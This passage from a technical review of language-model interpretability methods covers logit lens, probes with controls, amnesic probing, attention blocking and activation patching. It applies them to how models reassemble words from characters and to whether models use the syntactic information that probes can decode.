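The maximum over layers hides this timing. Llama's best scores belong to the second stage and say nothing about how much the model had recovered early on. Yang and colleagues compared early recovery with robustness in models of several sizes. These are the accuracies on ARC-Easy with normal tokens, and the change in percentage points when the models received characters:

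| Model | Normal tokens (%) | Change with characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 89.6 | −24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.3 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6 | −2.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0 | −33.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8 | −3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 83.5 | −58.4 |

In the Qwen and Gemma families, the larger models recover more words early and lose less accuracy. But larger models may simply be better at both, whether or not early recovery helps preserve accuracy. Models with similar recovery curves can also lose very different amounts of accuracy on the same input. The curves for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are broadly similar, but Mistral-7B's accuracy falls by 58.4 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 2.3.

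Word length could affect the results here as context length does in BERT, because a model has to combine more positions to assemble a longer word. The three models also use different tokenizers, so their targets differ. Yang and colleagues plotted separate curves for tokens of different lengths, and the pattern across layers stayed the same within each model. A different mix of long and short targets is therefore unlikely to explain why Gemma's curve levels off early and Llama's rises twice.

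### When the readout fits some layers better than others

Llama's second rise has at least two possible explanations. The model may assemble more words in its later layers, or it may have assembled them earlier in a form that the input embedding matrix decodes poorly. A fixed readout uses the same directions at every layer, but the model can store information in different directions at different layers.

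The logit lens shows the problem in its simplest form. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write out what it measures for a question with two possible answers. Let u₊ and u₋ be the output vectors for the two answer tokens, and let v = u₊ − u₋. The model's final preference between the answers, as the difference between their log-probabilities, is the inner product of v with the last hidden state after normalisation. The logit lens makes the same calculation at layer ℓ:

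preference at layer ℓ = Norm(h(ℓ)) · v

Since h(ℓ) is a running sum of updates, the reading moves towards an answer when updates have a component along v. An update perpendicular to v changes the reading only through the rescaling.

In a toy example with two-dimensional hidden states, the state after layer 5 is (1, 0) if the answer is yes and (−1, 0) if it is no, and v is (0, 1). A linear probe gets every example right, but the logit lens gives 0 in both cases, so its accuracy is at chance. Layer 6 then adds (0, 1) for yes and (0, −1) for no, and the logit lens becomes perfect as well. The answer therefore first appears in the logit lens curve at layer 6, although layer 6 only copied it into a direction that the output matrix can read.

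Llama-3.2-3B ties its input and output embeddings, so part of its second rise could come from words the model is about to predict. But these predictions mostly occur at the end of the preceding word, outside the target's own span, and the second rise remains when the analysis is restricted to that span. Prediction alone is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, though a change of format still could.

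A trained lens, such as the tuned lens, can test whether information changes format between layers. If the plain logit lens fails at layer 10 but the tuned lens succeeds on new text, the information was present there in a different format. If both fail, the information may be absent, or stored in a way that no linear map can decode. The tuned lens learns to match the model's final output, so a map for recovering words would need a different target, such as the word's normal input vector, predicted from the hidden state at the word's last letter.

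Yang and colleagues do not report a test of this kind. If such a map raised Llama's early scores nearly to the level of its late ones, most of the second stage would be a change of format. If the early scores stayed near a quarter, the case for later assembly would be much stronger. To rule out memorisation, the map's training data would have to exclude the test words. The map would also need a control at every layer, because a lens fitted separately to each layer may memorise more easily from some layers than from others.

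### Layer curves across many models

Some properties can't be assigned to a single layer. Li and Subramani found that inflection stayed decodable at every depth in all six languages they tested. When probe accuracy is this flat across layers, the layer where it peaks has little meaning.

Lexeme accuracy fell with depth, but its selectivity stayed close to zero, so accuracy on the random labels must have fallen by about as much. The decline probably reflects the linear probe's weakening ability to recognise individual words, rather than anything specific to the relation between "walk" and "walked". They also probed only the last token of each word, which they acknowledge may not suit every model. The decline therefore applies only to that position, and the word's identity may be easier to decode elsewhere.

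The best layer for a probe can shift from early to late in the network depending on which token positions the probe reads. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal et al., 2026) compared layers in 25 models on 13 datasets, including sentiment classification, sentence similarity and multiple-choice questions. The models in the main comparison had between 66 and 581 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The best layer was an early one in 61.1% of runs when the probe read the average of all token positions, and a late one in 66.8% of runs when it read CLS, a special token that models such as BERT use to summarise a text.

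These two percentages come from sets of models and tasks that are not perfectly matched. The models trained to produce sentence vectors give a cleaner comparison, because the same models peak early under averaging and near the last layer under CLS. According to Batra and colleagues, averaging picks up evidence at the individual words, which is available early, whereas the CLS summary token carries that evidence only after attention has gathered it. On this account, neither peak is wrong, because they show where different tokens carry the evidence.

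The best layer also depends on the task, so researchers can't identify one layer for a model and always reuse it. In classification, 42.2% of runs peaked in the first third of the network, while runs on tasks that compare two sentences more often peaked in the middle or later.

Choosing the best layer by its score also exaggerates how good it is. Over 383 combinations of encoder model, dataset and other settings, the best layer beat the last one by 3.0 points on average, but some of that gap is luck because the same scores were used to pick the best layer and to measure its advantage. Batra and colleagues also built a selector that needs no labels. It ranks layers by the geometry of their hidden states, such as how many directions they spread over, and mildly favors layers about four-fifths of the way up. The layers it chose beat the last layer by 1.2 points (95% interval 0.85 to 1.54). Luck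 in the probe scores cannot affect this selection, so the 1.2-point gain is better evidence that intermediate layers can be more useful than the last.

Larger models show the same advantage. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) covers nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. It also points out that a layer number doesn't fully specify what a probe reads, which can be the residual stream or the output of a step within the layer, such as a normalisation. In all nine models, probes of intermediate layers after the second normalisation did better than probes of the last layer's residual stream. This comparison changes both the depth and the place within the layer, so the study also probes the residual stream at 60% of the network's depth to isolate the effect of depth.

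### What a layer claim should report

To judge the claim that Llama-3.2-3B recovers most words in its middle-to-late layers, readers need to know the readout and which positions were searched. When the input embedding matrix is used to read out those layers, most canonical tokens appear in the top five at some position in the question. The pattern persists when only the positions of a word's own letters count. Using a different matrix, using a trained lens or searching only at the last letter could each change the layers at which recovery rises.

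The control must also be measured at every layer. Hidden states change with depth, and so does the share of common words in their top-five lists, especially in a model with tied matrices. A swapped or shifted-span score from one layer therefore can't be used as the chance level at another. If the control score also rose during Llama's second stage, some of the hits in that stage would be accidental. For a trained probe, accuracy on both the real task and the control task should be reported at every layer, because selectivity can rank layers differently from accuracy, as it did in ELMo. Comparing tasks also requires matched context lengths or a separate curve for each range of lengths.

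A comparison of layers should report uncertainty in the chosen layer as well as in the scores. A researcher can resample the test questions many times, find the layer where the score peaks or first rises in each sample, and report the range of layers. Each resample should draw whole questions, because hidden states from the same question are not independent. If the probe is trained, repeating the procedure with new random seeds also accounts for variation from training.

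The resulting ranges can be wide. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated two boundaries between stages of processing in several models, with a confidence interval for each. In Llama-3-8B, the intervals ran from layer 2 to 24 for the first boundary and from 9 to 30 for the second. In Llama-3-70B, they ran from 3 to 62 and from 16 to 76, each about three-quarters of the network. In Qwen1.5-14B, their widths were close to zero. The paper attributes the wide intervals to gradual transitions rather than a failure of the method, but a noisy estimate would also produce them. In either case, an interval of 59 layers does not support placing a boundary at any particular layer.

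## From decodable to used: tests by intervention

Even a layer curve with a control at every point shows only that a readout can recover information from the hidden states. The rest of the model may not use that information. Ding and Zhang's probe, for example, usually found the correct answer in models that then gave the wrong one. Control tasks, shifted spans and position baselines cannot show whether the model uses the information, because they test where a readout's score comes from without changing the model's computation.

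To find out whether a model uses information, researchers change its hidden states and see how the output changes. Barez and colleagues contrast two ways to do this. One is to remove the information and check whether the model does worse. The other is activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from a run on a different input to test whether the information in the inserted state is enough to produce the behaviour.

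### Subtracting a word from its own letters

Yang and colleagues used removal to test whether the words that models rebuild from characters help them answer questions. They treat the output vector w_t of a canonical token t as the direction that stands for that word. If the word's characters occupy positions s to e − 1, they change the hidden state at each of these positions j:

h_j ← h_j − ⟨h_j, w_t⟩ w_t

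The inner product ⟨h_j, w_t⟩ is also the score that a logit lens without normalisation would give to t. In "natural gas", the subtraction for "gas" affects the hidden states above "g", "a" and "s" but not those above "natural". Yang and colleagues apply the subtraction at every layer from a starting layer ℓ₀ to the last one, measure the model's accuracy on character input, and repeat the test with other starting layers.

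In all three models, accuracy drops substantially when the subtraction starts in the early layers, where words first become decodable. As the starting layer moves deeper, accuracy quickly recovers and then levels off. In Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of the canonical tokens are decodable in the early layers, yet starting there greatly reduces accuracy, while starting after most of the tokens have become decodable has little effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that the words recovered early matter most and that those recovered later are largely redundant.

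The design exaggerates this contrast, because a subtraction that starts at layer 3 also covers every layer covered by one that starts at layer 20. Almost any harmful change would do more damage if it began earlier. Subtracting in separate blocks of layers, such as 1 to 5 and 6 to 10, would give a fairer comparison. The small effect of a late start also does not establish redundancy, because attention may by then have copied the words to later positions, which the subtraction does not reach.

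### Is the subtraction a projection?

A projection removes a vector's whole component along one direction and changes nothing else. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) gives the standard form:

h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

where ŵ has length 1. Yang and colleagues' formula looks the same, but they do not state that w_t has length 1. If its length is ‖w‖, the inner product after the subtraction is

⟨h′, w⟩ = (1 − ‖w‖²) ⟨h, w⟩

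This is zero only when ‖w‖ = 1. If w has length 0.5, three-quarters of the component remains. If w has length 2, the component changes sign and triples in size. For example, if h = (1, 1) and w = (2, 0), the formula gives (−3, 1), while a true projection gives (0, 1).

Repeating the subtraction at every layer compounds the error. If no layer writes anything new along w, each subtraction multiplies the component by 1 − ‖w‖². If w has length 0.5, less than 6% of the component would be left after ten layers, which is close to complete removal. If w is longer than about 1.41, the component would grow with every repetition, so starting at an early layer would distort the hidden states far more than starting at a late one. The resulting accuracy curve could look much like the reported one, even if the model did not use the word. Yang and colleagues' code may well normalise the vectors, which would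 eliminate the problem.

Yang and colleagues find words with the input embedding matrix but subtract output vectors. A word's input and output vectors are the same in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-3B, which tie the two matrices, but may be nearly orthogonal in Qwen2.5-7B, which does not. Subtracting the output vector for "gas" in Qwen2.5-7B might therefore barely change the component that the recovery score measures. Measuring the recovery score again after the subtraction would show whether the word was gone.

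### Removing random directions instead

A drop in accuracy after a removal may simply mean that the model tolerates no interference at that point. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced a control for this. They wanted to know whether BERT uses properties such as part of speech to predict words, and their method has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier with weights W to predict the property from the hidden states.
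2. Replace each hidden state h with Ph, where the projection P satisfies WP = 0, so that this classifier has nothing left to read.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always choosing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered hidden states on to the model's word-prediction layer and measure how often it still gives the right word.

For the control, they removed the same number of random directions. If this did as much damage as removing the property, they found no evidence that the model uses the property. These are their results for BERT's last layer, in per cent. The input contained the word to be predicted, so accuracy before any removal was about 94%:

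| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
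| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing grammatical relations causes the largest loss, 87 points, but removing the same number of random directions causes nearly as much, since taking away 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions leaves little information of any kind. The evidence that BERT uses the 45 part-of-speech tags is much stronger. Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of decodable information that the model does not seem to need. A probe for the start of a phrase is 85.1% accurate, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer, yet word prediction gets no worse when that information is removed. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had practically no correlation with how much removing the property hurt word prediction.

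Elazar and colleagues added a second check, which they call selectivity (unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure). They gave the correct labels back to the model as extra input and retrained its word-prediction layer. With the 12 part-of-speech tags, accuracy rose to 97.3%, so the loss of the tags was enough to explain the damage. With grammatical relations, it reached only 73.8%, which means the removal had destroyed other information too.

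The result of the random-direction control depends heavily on how precisely the researcher removes the property. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. With the original procedure, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of them. For the 45 tags, word accuracy was 4.9% after random removal and 14.6% after targeted removal. This is probably because the procedure removed so many directions, 765 for the tags and 779 for grammatical relations. That many random directions cover practically the whole 768-dimensional space, while the learned ones overlap and leave part of it intact.

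They then tried mean projection, which removes only one direction per label, from the average hidden state of all other examples to the average for that label. Removing the directions for the 45 tags lowered word accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% for 45 random directions. For grammatical relations, the accuracies were 79.5% and 94.0%. A third method, LEACE, which provably removes everything a linear classifier could use, also passed the control for all three properties. The evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations is therefore stronger than the original experiment suggested, although the effect is much smaller.

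When the control removes very few directions, it has the opposite weakness and is too easy to pass. A random direction in a space of 3,000 dimensions contains on average 1/3,000 of a vector's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In their test sentences, the answer depends on exactly two features: how the meaning of a replaced phrase relates to that of the original, and whether the surrounding sentence preserves or reverses that relation. Removing one or both features from the last hidden state of a RoBERTa model with 79.8% accuracy changed its accuracy by less than 0.4 points. Even removing the answer itself lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

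The model almost certainly uses the answer despite the last result, because enough of it must have survived the removal in a form that the linear classifiers could not detect but the model's output layer could use. Rozanova and colleagues therefore also tried the reverse, keeping only the directions that the probes had found and deleting everything else, which they considered more informative. A removal that has no effect is weak evidence that a model does not use a property, and the same caution applies to the phrase-boundary result for BERT.

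Yang and colleagues report no random-direction control. They remove a single direction per word, so removing a random one of the same length would probably do little harm, unless the missing normalisation matters. Subtracting the vector of a wrong word, such as "oil" at the letters of "gas", would be a more demanding control. Output vectors may have much in common, and removing the shared part could hurt the model whichever word it came from. If subtracting "oil" lowered accuracy about as much as subtracting "gas", the damage would not be evidence that the model relies on having rebuilt "gas".

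Their method does avoid the problem that later layers can restore information removed at a single layer. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* reports a similar effect for a direction that distinguishes text a small Pythia model has memorised. After the direction was projected out at layer 4, the probe's signal fell from 0.643 to 0.161 at that layer but had partly recovered by layer 6, and the model still recited the text. Yang and colleagues subtract the word again at every later layer, which stops the model from rebuilding it along the same direction, although not along others.

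### Blocking attention among a word's letters

Yang and colleagues' second intervention prevents the word from forming in the first place. A model can only combine "g", "a" and "s" if attention moves information between their positions. Before the softmax, each attention head has a score A_jk for how strongly position j attends to position k. For a word that covers positions s to e − 1, they set

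A_jk ← −∞ for all j and k in the span

The softmax turns a score of −∞ into a weight of zero. Each letter can still attend to the rest of the text before it, and later positions can still attend to each letter. Taken literally, the formula blocks attention from each letter to itself as well as attention between letters.

As with the subtraction, they blocked attention from a starting layer to the last one. Starting early lowered accuracy substantially, while starting late had a much smaller effect. They also blocked attention in only the first five layers and measured recovery at every layer. Recovery scores fell in all three models and on all four benchmarks. The blocking results are more informative than the subtraction because they link the same early attention to both the decoded words and the answers.

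One worry is that the model might simply break down. To check this, Yang and colleagues gave a model the question "What is the capital of France?" one character at a time and blocked attention only among the six letters of "France". These are some of the probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | Normal | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.9998 | 0.181 |
| Rome | not in top ten | 0.169 |
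| Berlin | not in top ten | 0.117 |
| Madrid | not in top ten | 0.066 |
| Toronto | not in top ten | 0.047 |
| Frankfurt | not in top ten | 0.038 |

The model evidently retained the information that the question asked for a city, and mostly that it asked for a European capital, but it had largely lost the information about which country. "Paris" remained the most likely answer, so either some information about France got through or Paris is the capital the model gives the highest probability by default. Frankfurt is not a capital, but it shares its first four letters with France, which may be a coincidence or a sign that later positions were reading the letters separately.

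The example is only one question, but it is good evidence that the damage was specific. It is weaker evidence for word recovery, because a model that recognised France from a combination of letters, without producing anything like its usual vector for the word, would depend on the same attention and fail in the same way. The fall in recovery scores makes this alternative less likely but does not exclude it. A useful control would block the same number of connections between the letters of "France" and those of earlier words. If accuracy hardly changed, the effect would depend on attention within the word rather than the amount of attention lost.

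### Recovery and robustness

If models depend on rebuilt words, those that rebuild more of them might be expected to cope better with characters. The scores on ARC-Easy do not follow this pattern, as the contrast between Llama and Qwen already suggested:

| Model | Highest recovery score (%) | Accuracy, normal tokens (%) | Accuracy, characters (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8 | 96.8 | 93.3 | −3.5 |
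| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 95.6 | 93.3 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.9 | 88.6 | 52.8 | −35.8 |

Gemma and Qwen answer equally well from characters, although the readout finds nearly twice as many words in Gemma. Within Gemma, the four benchmarks rank the same by recovery as by robustness, from ARC-Easy (96.8% recovered, 3.5 points lost) to OpenbookQA (95.7% recovered, 7.8 points lost). But all four recovery scores lie within about one point of each other, so the match could easily be luck. Qwen comes close to the same order. There is no such relation in Llama, where ARC-Easy has the second-highest recovery but the largest loss.

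These numbers are consistent with models using recovered words, but only if the highest score over all layers is the wrong measure. Llama's highest score comes from its later layers, where the subtraction hardly affects its answers, and its recovery in early layers is far lower. But early recovery is not enough to make a model robust, since Mistral-7B loses far more accuracy than Qwen despite a similar recovery curve. A model also has to do something useful with the words, which a recovery score does not measure.

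### Patching the pieces of a split word

Busigin and Pinter used activation patching to find the components that assemble a word from its pieces. They chose words that the tokenizer of Llama 2-7B keeps whole, split them artificially in two, and used the hidden state of each unsplit word as a reference. They measured success by canonicity, the cosine similarity between this reference and the hidden state at the last piece of the split word, both taken from layer 30 of 32. Canonicity also predicts whether the model's most likely next token is the same as for the unsplit word. It was the same for 78% of the split words in the highest fifth by canonicity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

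They then formed pairs in which one split works well and the other badly, and which have one piece in common:

- **Same last piece.** "po" + "or" gives a good representation of "poor" (0.91), while "err" + "or" gives a bad one of "error" (0.48). The last position receives the same token in both, so any difference must come from the first piece through attention.
- **Same first piece.** "fo" + "lder" works well for "folder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" badly for "food" (0.51). Attention has the same first piece to draw on in both, so the difference must arise mainly from how the model processes the last piece.

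To patch a component, they copied its output from the good run into the bad run and let the model finish. In the first example, they checked whether the hidden state for "err" + "or" moved towards "poor". The score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

gap closed = (patched − bad run) / (good run − bad run)

where all three terms are similarities to the good run's unsplit word. On average this similarity was about 0.43 in the bad run and 0.95 in the good one.

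When the last piece was the same, patching the attention output of Layer 1 (the model's second layer, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap, more than any other component at any layer. When the first piece was the same, that patch closed only 1%, while patching the MLP output of Layer 1 closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention first brings in a signal about the earlier piece and that the MLP then combines it with the piece at its own position. Three attention heads together accounted for 39% of the gap.

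Attention also moves information between ordinary words, so the 53% might have nothing to do with assembling words. Busigin and Pinter repeated the patch with 1,000 two-word sequences, in pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". These have no unsplit version to compare against, so for both cases they measured similarity to the good run's own hidden state at layer 30. By this measure, the patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for word pairs. The difference is large, but the two cases are not perfectly matched. Changing "err" to "po" makes a different word, while changing "the" to "a" barely alters what "cat" means, and that small change may happen in later layers.

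They also tested behaviour directly, and included the kind of wrong-word control that would be useful for Yang and colleagues' subtraction. Instead of the matching word's activation, they inserted one from an unrelated word at the same place. The table shows how often the model's most likely next token was the one it would give after the good run's unsplit word, in per cent:

| Component patched | No patch | Unrelated word | Matching word | Good run |
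|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 attention, same last piece | 3.5 | 3.9 | 27.6 | 60.4 |
| Layer 1 MLP, same first piece | 1.9 | 2.9 | 26.8 | 64.0 |

Interference alone therefore explains almost none of the effect. The inserted activation carries information about a particular word, and the rest of the model uses that information.

These results, from a better-controlled method, support the early attention stage in Yang and colleagues' account. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested. For words split into two pieces, the models with rotary position encoding, which most current language models use, needed between one and five layers to close 80% of the gap. For words split into six pieces, Llama 2-7B took until layer 6. Yang and colleagues masked the first five layers, which is about the same range, but the second rise in Llama-3.2-3B's recovery curve comes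 far later.

The method applies only to words that have their own token, so the results may not hold for rare words and names that the tokenizer always splits. Canonicity also counts a word as badly assembled if the model represents it in an unusual but usable way.

### When probes and behaviour disagree

Comparing probe scores with behaviour is less conclusive than an intervention but takes much less work, so researchers can do it for many models. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover the grammatical structure of sentences in 32 models. They then tested the same models on BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs (two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical). A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

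None of three types of syntax probe significantly predicted models' overall BLiMP scores. The best explained about 5% of the differences between models. The relation was significant for only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words like "himself" with the word they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues are suspicious of that exception because a control probe trained on word similarity, not syntax, could also correlate strongly with a BLiMP test of word forms.

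They also looked at individual sentences from four of the hardest tests. For subject–verb agreement, they checked whether the probe had found the link between the subject and its verb, and whether the model had preferred the correct sentence. The two results matched in only 40% to 60% of cases, about what we would expect if they were unrelated. For example, if a probe found the link 60% of the time and a model independently chose correctly 80% of the time, the results would match in 56% of cases.

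This is strong evidence against using a probe score to predict how well a model handles grammar, but it does not show that the models ignore the structure the probes find. Models can all rely on the same information and still differ in performance for other reasons. A probe for complete sentence trees may also mostly measure links that are irrelevant to a particular pair.

A probe's accuracy can also track the model's behaviour at some token positions but not at others. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, asked models to judge sentences with "yes" or "no", for example on whether they were grammatical or plausible. They trained probes to predict the correct judgement from hidden states at either the tokens of the sentence or the tokens of the model's answer. Across models, tasks and types of prompt, the correlation between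 probe accuracy and the models' own accuracy (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation from −1 to 1) was 0.62 at the answer tokens and −0.15 at the sentence tokens.

Part of the higher correlation may be trivial. Agreement between probe predictions at the answer tokens and the model's behaviour was highest in the earliest layers, where a hidden state consists largely of its own token's input vector. If that token is the "yes" or "no" that the model has just written, the probe can read the answer directly.

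Waldis and colleagues then blocked attention from the instruction to everything after it. The models' accuracy fell by 58 percentage points, while probe accuracy fell by only 0.8 points at the sentence tokens and 3.0 at the answer tokens. When they blocked attention from the instruction to the sentence alone, the models' accuracy fell by 4 points. The models therefore encode much the same information about a sentence whether or not they can attend to the instruction.

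Accuracy fell by 58 points, from about 66% with the instruction to about 8%, far below the 50% that guessing "yes" or "no" would give. Without access to the instruction, the models must mostly have stopped answering "yes" or "no". The experiment shows that a probe can succeed when the model has no information about which task to perform, which is different from a model attempting the task and failing to use the information in its representations.

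Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, looked for that second kind of failure. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one leaving, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. Linguists call this relation *control*. A model that always picks the nearest name gets the first type right and the second wrong. The benchmark has 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, half of each type. On the "promised" type, Qwen3-0.6B Instruct answered only 25.0% of questions correctly, although a linear probe identified the right person 90.3% of the time. The logit lens scored 66.7%.

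Much of this gap comes from the probe. Lu and colleagues retrained it with one verb left out at a time, then tested it on sentences with that main verb. On the "promised" type, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 47.2%, slightly below chance. The probe had evidently learned which verbs go with which answer, much as a part-of-speech probe can memorise words. The same happened in all the smaller models. The probe generalised to new verbs only in Qwen3-14B Instruct, where its accuracy was 97.2%.

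The larger model is therefore the better test of whether information goes unused. Its accuracy on the "promised" type was 79.2% when it answered questions and 58.3% when it chose between paraphrases. But in two other formats, where Lu and colleagues averaged over both orders of the answer options, its accuracy was 93.8% and 95.8%. The model can evidently use the information in some formats, so the gap depends largely on the task format.

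Lu and colleagues also intervened on hidden states. In Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, adding the probe's direction at various strengths changed no answer from wrong to right. Patching in hidden states from another sentence did repair some wrong answers. At layer 26, patches from a sentence the model had answered correctly repaired 37 percentage points more of them than patches from one it had answered incorrectly. In the two base models they tested, patching worked best at or near the layer where the probe did best. In two instruction-tuned models, it worked best ten layers later.

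The size of that shift is uncertain. The ten-layer shift for Qwen3-0.6B Instruct is based on layer 16, the best probe layer across all sentences. For the "promised" type alone, the best layer is 19, which reduces the shift to seven layers. In the 14-billion-parameter model, probing different tokens moves the best probe layer from 17 to 22 and halves the shift. Each comparison also uses at most 24 sentences and the best layer chosen from many.
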